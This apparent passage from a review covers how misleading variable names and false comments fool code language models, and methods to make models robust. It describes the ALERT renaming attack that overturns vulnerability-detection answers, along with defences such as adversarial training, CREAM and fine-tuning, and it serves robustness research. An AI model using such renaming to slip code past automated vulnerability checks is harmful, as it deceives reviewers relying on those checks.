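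Most of the models were also trained on the original files, so they may have memorized some of the first answers. Every test program was one on which a model had failed, so the shares restored don't show how often renaming causes failures. When Shen and colleagues judged models' answers about variable types, renaming made little difference.

### Large models and written reasoning

Unlike tests of answers alone, these experiments can distinguish a model that lacks the correct result from one that has it and then loses it. They found cases where a model lost a correct answer and cases where it failed to use an ability it had. The question is still open for misleading names, because no published study seems to have probed for a variable's true role, or a program's true result, while a false name leads the model toward a wrong answer. If a probe still classified `largest` as a gatherer when the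 model answered 5, that would be good evidence that the name had overridden a correct reading of the code.

None of the experiments that changed names used a model with more than 12 billion parameters. Probing requires access to hidden states, which the developers of the strongest commercial models don't give to outsiders. The probes for variable roles also scored almost the same on all five models, from 2 to 12 billion parameters, so there is no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

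Most of these experiments also examined a model just before it gave a direct answer. A reasoning model can write out the value of `largest` after each step and use that text later, so its hidden state at one moment captures only part of its work. It would be useful to probe the hidden state of a model like Claude Opus 4.6 just before the model writes `attraction`, to see whether that state already represents a repelling force.

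## Attempts to train models out of relying on names

Researchers have tried to make models rely less on names by changing the training data and by changing how a trained model processes a program. The first two methods below date from 2022 and are mainly of historical interest, since their models were far smaller than today's. Newer methods mostly aim more broadly to teach models to follow what a program does, and hardly anyone has tested them on misleading names or false comments.

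### Retraining on the names that fooled a model

In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) first built ALERT, a program that fools models by renaming variables. They tested it on copies of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT trained to detect vulnerable code, recognize clones or identify a program's author. ALERT chose names that fit the surrounding code, such as `queue` in place of `buffer`, so that the result would seem natural to a programmer. It first replaced the variables that mattered most to the prediction, and searched more widely if the model's answer didn't change. In vulnerability detection, it overturned 54% of CodeBERT's correct answers and 77% of GraphCodeBERT's.

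Adversarial training adds programs with misleading names to a model's training data. Yang and colleagues used ALERT to rename the programs each model had learned from, and added at most one renamed version of each. They chose the first version that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that most lowered its confidence in the right answer. They then trained the models further on the enlarged set and tested them on the renamed test programs that had fooled them before. Average accuracy on these programs over the three tasks rose from 0% to 87.6% for CodeBERT and to 92.3% for GraphCodeBERT.

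The starting point of 0% exaggerates the gain, because the test contained only programs that the original copies had misclassified. A second copy of CodeBERT with ordinary training would probably have got some of them right, since ALERT had picked the names to exploit one particular copy. The researchers tested the retrained models on these old examples but did not attack the models again, as a real attacker would. Accuracy was lower, at 67.9% and 75.9%, on renamed programs that a different search method had found. The researchers did not report the retrained models' accuracy on unchanged programs in this test, so it is unclear how much retraining reduced it, if at all.

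### Subtracting what the names suggest

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) wanted to keep the useful influence of names and remove the harmful part. In their opening example, a model correctly suggests `sort` as the name of a function. Renaming the variable `arr` to `f` makes the model suggest `open` instead, perhaps because functions that open a file often call it `f`.

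Their method, CREAM, runs the same model on three inputs: the code without its identifiers, the full code, and the identifiers alone. Each run gives every candidate answer a score. During training, the model must learn to predict the right answer from the code without identifiers, from the identifiers alone and from the average of all three scores. It therefore learns what it would guess from the names by themselves. When the trained model makes a prediction, CREAM discounts that guess:

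final score = score without names + score for full code + (1 − α) × score for names alone

The number α ranges from 0, where there is no discount, to 1, where the guess from names alone no longer counts. Names still have some influence at 1 because the full code contains them.

This example has invented scores for two sorting functions, one with misleading names and one with fitting names. The right answer is `sort` for both:

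| Function and candidate | Without names | Full code | Names alone | Final, α = 0 | Final, α = 0.6 | Final, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names, `sort` | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Misleading names, `open` | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Fitting names, `sort` | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Fitting names, `open` | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

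With no discount, the misleading names lead the model to answer `open` for the first function. With the full discount, it gets the first function right but the second wrong, because the names had helped it choose between closely scored answers. An α of 0.6 gives the right answer for both. The real models behaved similarly. On ordinary programs, scores peaked at an α of around 0.6 and then fell, while on renamed programs they kept rising up to an α of 1.

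For the renamed programs, Gao and colleagues replaced each identifier with a random one from the same dataset. These are CodeBERT's results, in percent, without and with CREAM:

| Task | Original programs | Renamed programs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming functions (F1, six languages) | 40.81 → 40.49 | 17.91 → 26.08 |
| Detecting defects (accuracy) | 63.47 → 64.05 | 57.24 → 62.01 |
| Sorting programs by the problem they solve (accuracy) | 97.96 → 98.28 | 95.76 → 97.56 |

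CodeBERT became more robust with almost no downside, though on function naming it still did much worse with random names than with the original ones. Most of the improvement came from the training rather than the subtraction. With the subtraction turned off (α = 0), the score for naming PHP functions still rose from 23.4% to 31.3%, compared with 35.8% for the complete method. Training thus accounted for about two thirds of that gain, and for an even larger share on the other two tasks. It probably helped because part of it forces the model to answer without any names.

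### Remedies that leave the model unchanged

Retraining a large model is expensive, and most users can't do it. Shen and colleagues gave programs names from other programs, then tried two changes to the prompt asking a model to summarize them. One added examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. The other added a warning that someone might have altered the names and an instruction to replace them with neutral ones before summarizing.

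With the original names, these prompts made little difference. With misleading names, several scores improved, but none reached the score for the original names. The best results for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also stayed below their scores with neutral names, about 15 and 16 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. The neutral-name score is roughly the limit for a renaming step, because even a perfect one would only remove false information, without restoring the original names. An ordinary renaming tool could do this without mistakes, but it would also discard the good names in other programs.

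A more ambitious approach is to have the model restore readable code first. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) obfuscated programs from four languages in five ways, including neutral and random names, and had models translate them into Python. In one condition, each model first rewrote the obfuscated program to be readable and then translated its own rewrite. The extra step lowered accuracy or left it unchanged for six of the seven models.

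Restoration repaired 70% of the GPT-4.1 translations that obfuscation had broken, but it broke 8% of those that had survived. If obfuscation breaks 7 of 100 programs that the model originally translated correctly, restoration repairs about 5 and breaks about 7 others. Any remedy for a strong model has this problem, because there are far more correct translations it could break than broken ones it could fix.

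*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents CodeSteer, a tool that adjusts a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. CodeSteer works backward from a program's printed result to find the statements that could affect it, then raises the model's attention to them. The test programs had meaningless names, dead code, tangled control flow and extra function calls, which together lowered the accuracy of four small models by 6 to 12 points. The researchers report that steering recovered much of the loss.

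Steered models also reasoned at greater length, which may explain part of the gain. Steering suits dead code better than false names. In the summing function called `find_max`, every line affects the result, so steering would draw attention to the name `largest` as well as to the plus sign.

### Fine-tuning on neutral names

Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They fine-tuned three small models to write summaries, using the original programs, the same programs with neutral names, or an equal mix of the two. The scores are again ROUGE-L:

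| Model | Training programs | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
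| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on neutral names helped most against misleading ones, but every model then did worse on ordinary programs. CodeT5 gained 3.26 points on misleading names and lost 1.79 on ordinary programs. Assuming every program has either fitting or misleading names and all points count equally, this training would raise CodeT5's average score only if more than 35% of programs were misnamed. The threshold is 29% for DeepSeek-Coder and 20% for CodeBERT. Misnaming might be that common in code written to deceive, but it almost certainly isn't in ordinary projects. Differences of one or two points on such measures are also weak evidence of how people would judge the summaries.

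Mixed training was the better choice for ordinary use. CodeT5 kept its normal score and gained as much on neutral names as it did from training on neutral names alone, but it gained only 0.65 points on misleading names. This is probably because the mix trained the models to use informative names when they are present and to manage without them when they aren't. A misleading name looks informative, so nothing in that training would teach a model to ignore it.

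*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) also supports using a mix. It reports that models fine-tuned to judge whether two programs are equivalent did best after training on equal parts of clean and altered programs.

Shen and colleagues did not train any model on misleading names, because there is no stable set of them to learn from. Neutral names follow one pattern, but misleading names taken from a random donor program can be anything, and the rule for choosing donors is arbitrary. A model might learn the quirks of one rule and still rely on misleading names from another source. Wang and colleagues could not rule this out in their 2023 experiment, because they tested each model only on the kind of scrambling it had trained on.

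### Pre-training on obfuscated code

Before fine-tuning, a model goes through pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which it learns from a huge body of text. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed this earlier stage. They took programs in seven languages and replaced up to 90% of the names of variables, functions and classes with placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0`. The models trained on 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated programs, learning to translate in both directions. To turn `FUNC_0` back into a fitting name, a model has to work out what the function is for from the function's code.

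The researchers trained models of four sizes in this way and compared them with models of the same sizes that had seen the same amount of ordinary text and code. They also gave the ordinary models a smaller dose of the translation pairs after pre-training. One test measured the percentage of programming problems that a model solved after behavior-preserving changes to the syntax of the code in the prompt. Another used unchanged problems in five languages:

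| Parameters | Changed syntax, ordinary training | Changed syntax, pairs added later | Changed syntax, pairs from the start | Unchanged, ordinary training | Unchanged, pairs from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 million | 9.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 491 million | 11.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 21.0 | 20.7 | 27.9 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 26.2 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 16.7 | 23.6 |

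The models improved on ordinary problems too, so there was no trade-off, unlike with fine-tuning. But this makes it harder to conclude that they rely less on names. The largest model's score rose by 37% on changed code and 41% on unchanged code, as one would expect if it had simply become better at programming.

The test only partly covers names. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists changes of this type, and three of them replace the most frequent variable's name with a CodeBERT suggestion, a random string or `VAR_0`. None of the three deliberately gives a variable a misleading name. If Paul and colleagues used the same list, one of their tests used a placeholder that their models had seen in training.

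Adding the translation pairs after pre-training hardly changed the scores. But this later training used 8 billion tokens, compared with 88 billion tokens of obfuscated code and pairs in the full method, so the amount may have mattered more than the timing. If the timing does matter, developers would have to include this training from the start rather than add it to an existing large model.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to represent different versions of a program alike if they do the same thing, including versions with random strings as variable names. This teaches the model that programs with different names can be equivalent, but random strings give it no practice at resisting names that misdescribe what the code does.

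### Learning from traces and rewards

A model can also learn directly what programs do when they run. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) released the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. Between pre-training and the final stages of training, the team trained it on many records from a Python interpreter that pair each action with its result. The model can simulate Python code step by step.

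For the summing function called `find_max`, such a record would show `largest` going from 0 to 2, 7 and 10. These are running totals, so a model has to use the plus sign rather than the names to predict them well. But real programs rarely have names this misleading, so a model trained on their records may seldom have to choose between the names and the code.

Another approach uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to predict outputs by dividing a program into blocks and writing down the variables' values after each one. A correct trace earns up to 2 points:

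trace reward = 2 × weight of the blocks before the first mistake / weight of all blocks

The correct final answer earns 2 more points, but only if the entire trace is right. If a model wrote that `largest` was 5 after the loop in `find_max`, it would get credit only for the first line, even if it then guessed the correct answer, 10.

The method, CodeThinker, raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on three output-prediction benchmarks to 82.6%, from 70.4% for the original model with a worked example in its prompt. Two other reinforcement learning methods reached 77.4% and 79.2%, and two methods that only train the model to imitate written solutions reached about 73%. Part of the gain on LiveCodeBench may come from familiarity with its problems, since the training programs came from LeetCode. The researchers removed training programs that closely resembled the test programs, but different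 solutions to the same problems could have remained.

They also removed all comments from the training programs, so this training never exposed the model to false ones. No one seems to have published results for the Code World Model or CodeThinker on programs with renamed identifiers or false comments. The test would take little work, because the renamed and commented versions of the output-prediction benchmarks already exist.

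Reasoning training more generally has had mixed effects. Most reasoning models coped well with the false text in CodeCrash, but in the tests by Spiess and colleagues, a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was hardly more resistant to renaming than plain Llama. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), models worked out types with the usual identifiers and again with rewritten ones. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its accuracy with the rewritten identifiers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, the best results among the leading models tested.

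Agents that work through a task in many steps may be less vulnerable. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested 13 model configurations on security puzzles that require finding a hidden string. Renaming all the identifiers had little effect on how many puzzles they solved, and misleading comments did little harm. A heavy obfuscation tool lowered their success, so the puzzles were not too easy to show an effect.

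### Direct training against false names and comments

No published study seems to have trained a large language model specifically to resist misleading names or false comments. Some developers of commercial models may have done this privately, since they reveal little about their training data.

The closest published attempt is by Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning*. They used a method called ProCURE to fine-tune four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on pairs of equivalent programs, each consisting of an original and an edited version. The edits included random or shuffled names, flipped if-else branches and reordered statements. Besides the usual training on the original programs, ProCURE trains the model to predict the tokens that an edit has changed and to attend more to the changed places.

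The main measure was the share of a model's correct completions that stayed correct after an edit. It rose by an average of 17.9 points across all types of edit, so the figure doesn't show how much the models improved on names. Shuffled names can be misleading, for example if `total` and `count` are swapped. But the models were completing programs from a description of what the finished code should do, which they could use to correct a false impression from the names. A model that has to judge an unfamiliar function has no such description.

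### Names as a first guess

A model that learned to ignore names would lose evidence that is usually right, and its summaries would get worse, as they did when Le and colleagues renamed whole classes. Even milder training for robustness can reduce performance. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on task descriptions with typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. The models usually became 4–6% less sensitive to such changes, but their success rate on programming problems dropped by 1–3%.

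Shen and colleagues don't recommend ignoring names. They call for training that keeps the benefits of natural code while checking whether a model's conclusions hold when the names change. One way to do this is to reward a model for using the name as a first guess and then checking it against the logic. The right answer would depend on the question, as with the summing function:

| Question | Function called `add_up` | Function called `find_max` |
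|---|---|---|
| What does it return for [2, 5, 3]? | 10 | 10 |
| What does it do? | Adds up the numbers | Adds up the numbers, although the name suggests the largest |
| Does it have a bug? | No sign of one | Probably, because either the name or the plus sign is wrong |

For `find_max`, a model that relied on the name would get the first two answers wrong, while one that ignored the name would get the third wrong because it would miss the conflict.

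The reward that Qin and colleagues designed could serve as a starting point. Renaming a variable changes only the names in a program's correct trace, and a false comment doesn't change the trace at all. Researchers could therefore make misleading versions of the training programs without working out new answers. Having introduced the conflicts between names and code, they would also know where to find them and could reward the model for pointing them out.

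Training would need many programs with fitting names and a penalty for false alarms. Otherwise, a model could learn to distrust every name, much as Claude Sonnet 4 called nearly every safe program unsafe in one of the security tests. Because there is no stable set of misleading names, the training examples should draw on varied sources, such as names from other programs, opposites like `min` and `max`, and outdated comments. The test should use a source left out of training, since a gain on familiar sources could mean only that the model had learned to recognize them.

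Models may already have some of the information they need to understand code without relying on names. Vasson and colleagues could still detect a variable's role in the hidden states after giving the variable a neutral name. If that information is also present when names are misleading, training might only need to teach models to use it better.

However, checking a name against the code takes room to reason, which a model that answers directly doesn't have. Tracing every function would be slower and take more compute, mostly to confirm names that were accurate. A model could instead trace only when the code seems to disagree with the name or when a mistake would be serious. When code calls a function the model can't see, the function's name may be the only evidence of what it does, and the model would do best to say that its answer relies on the name.
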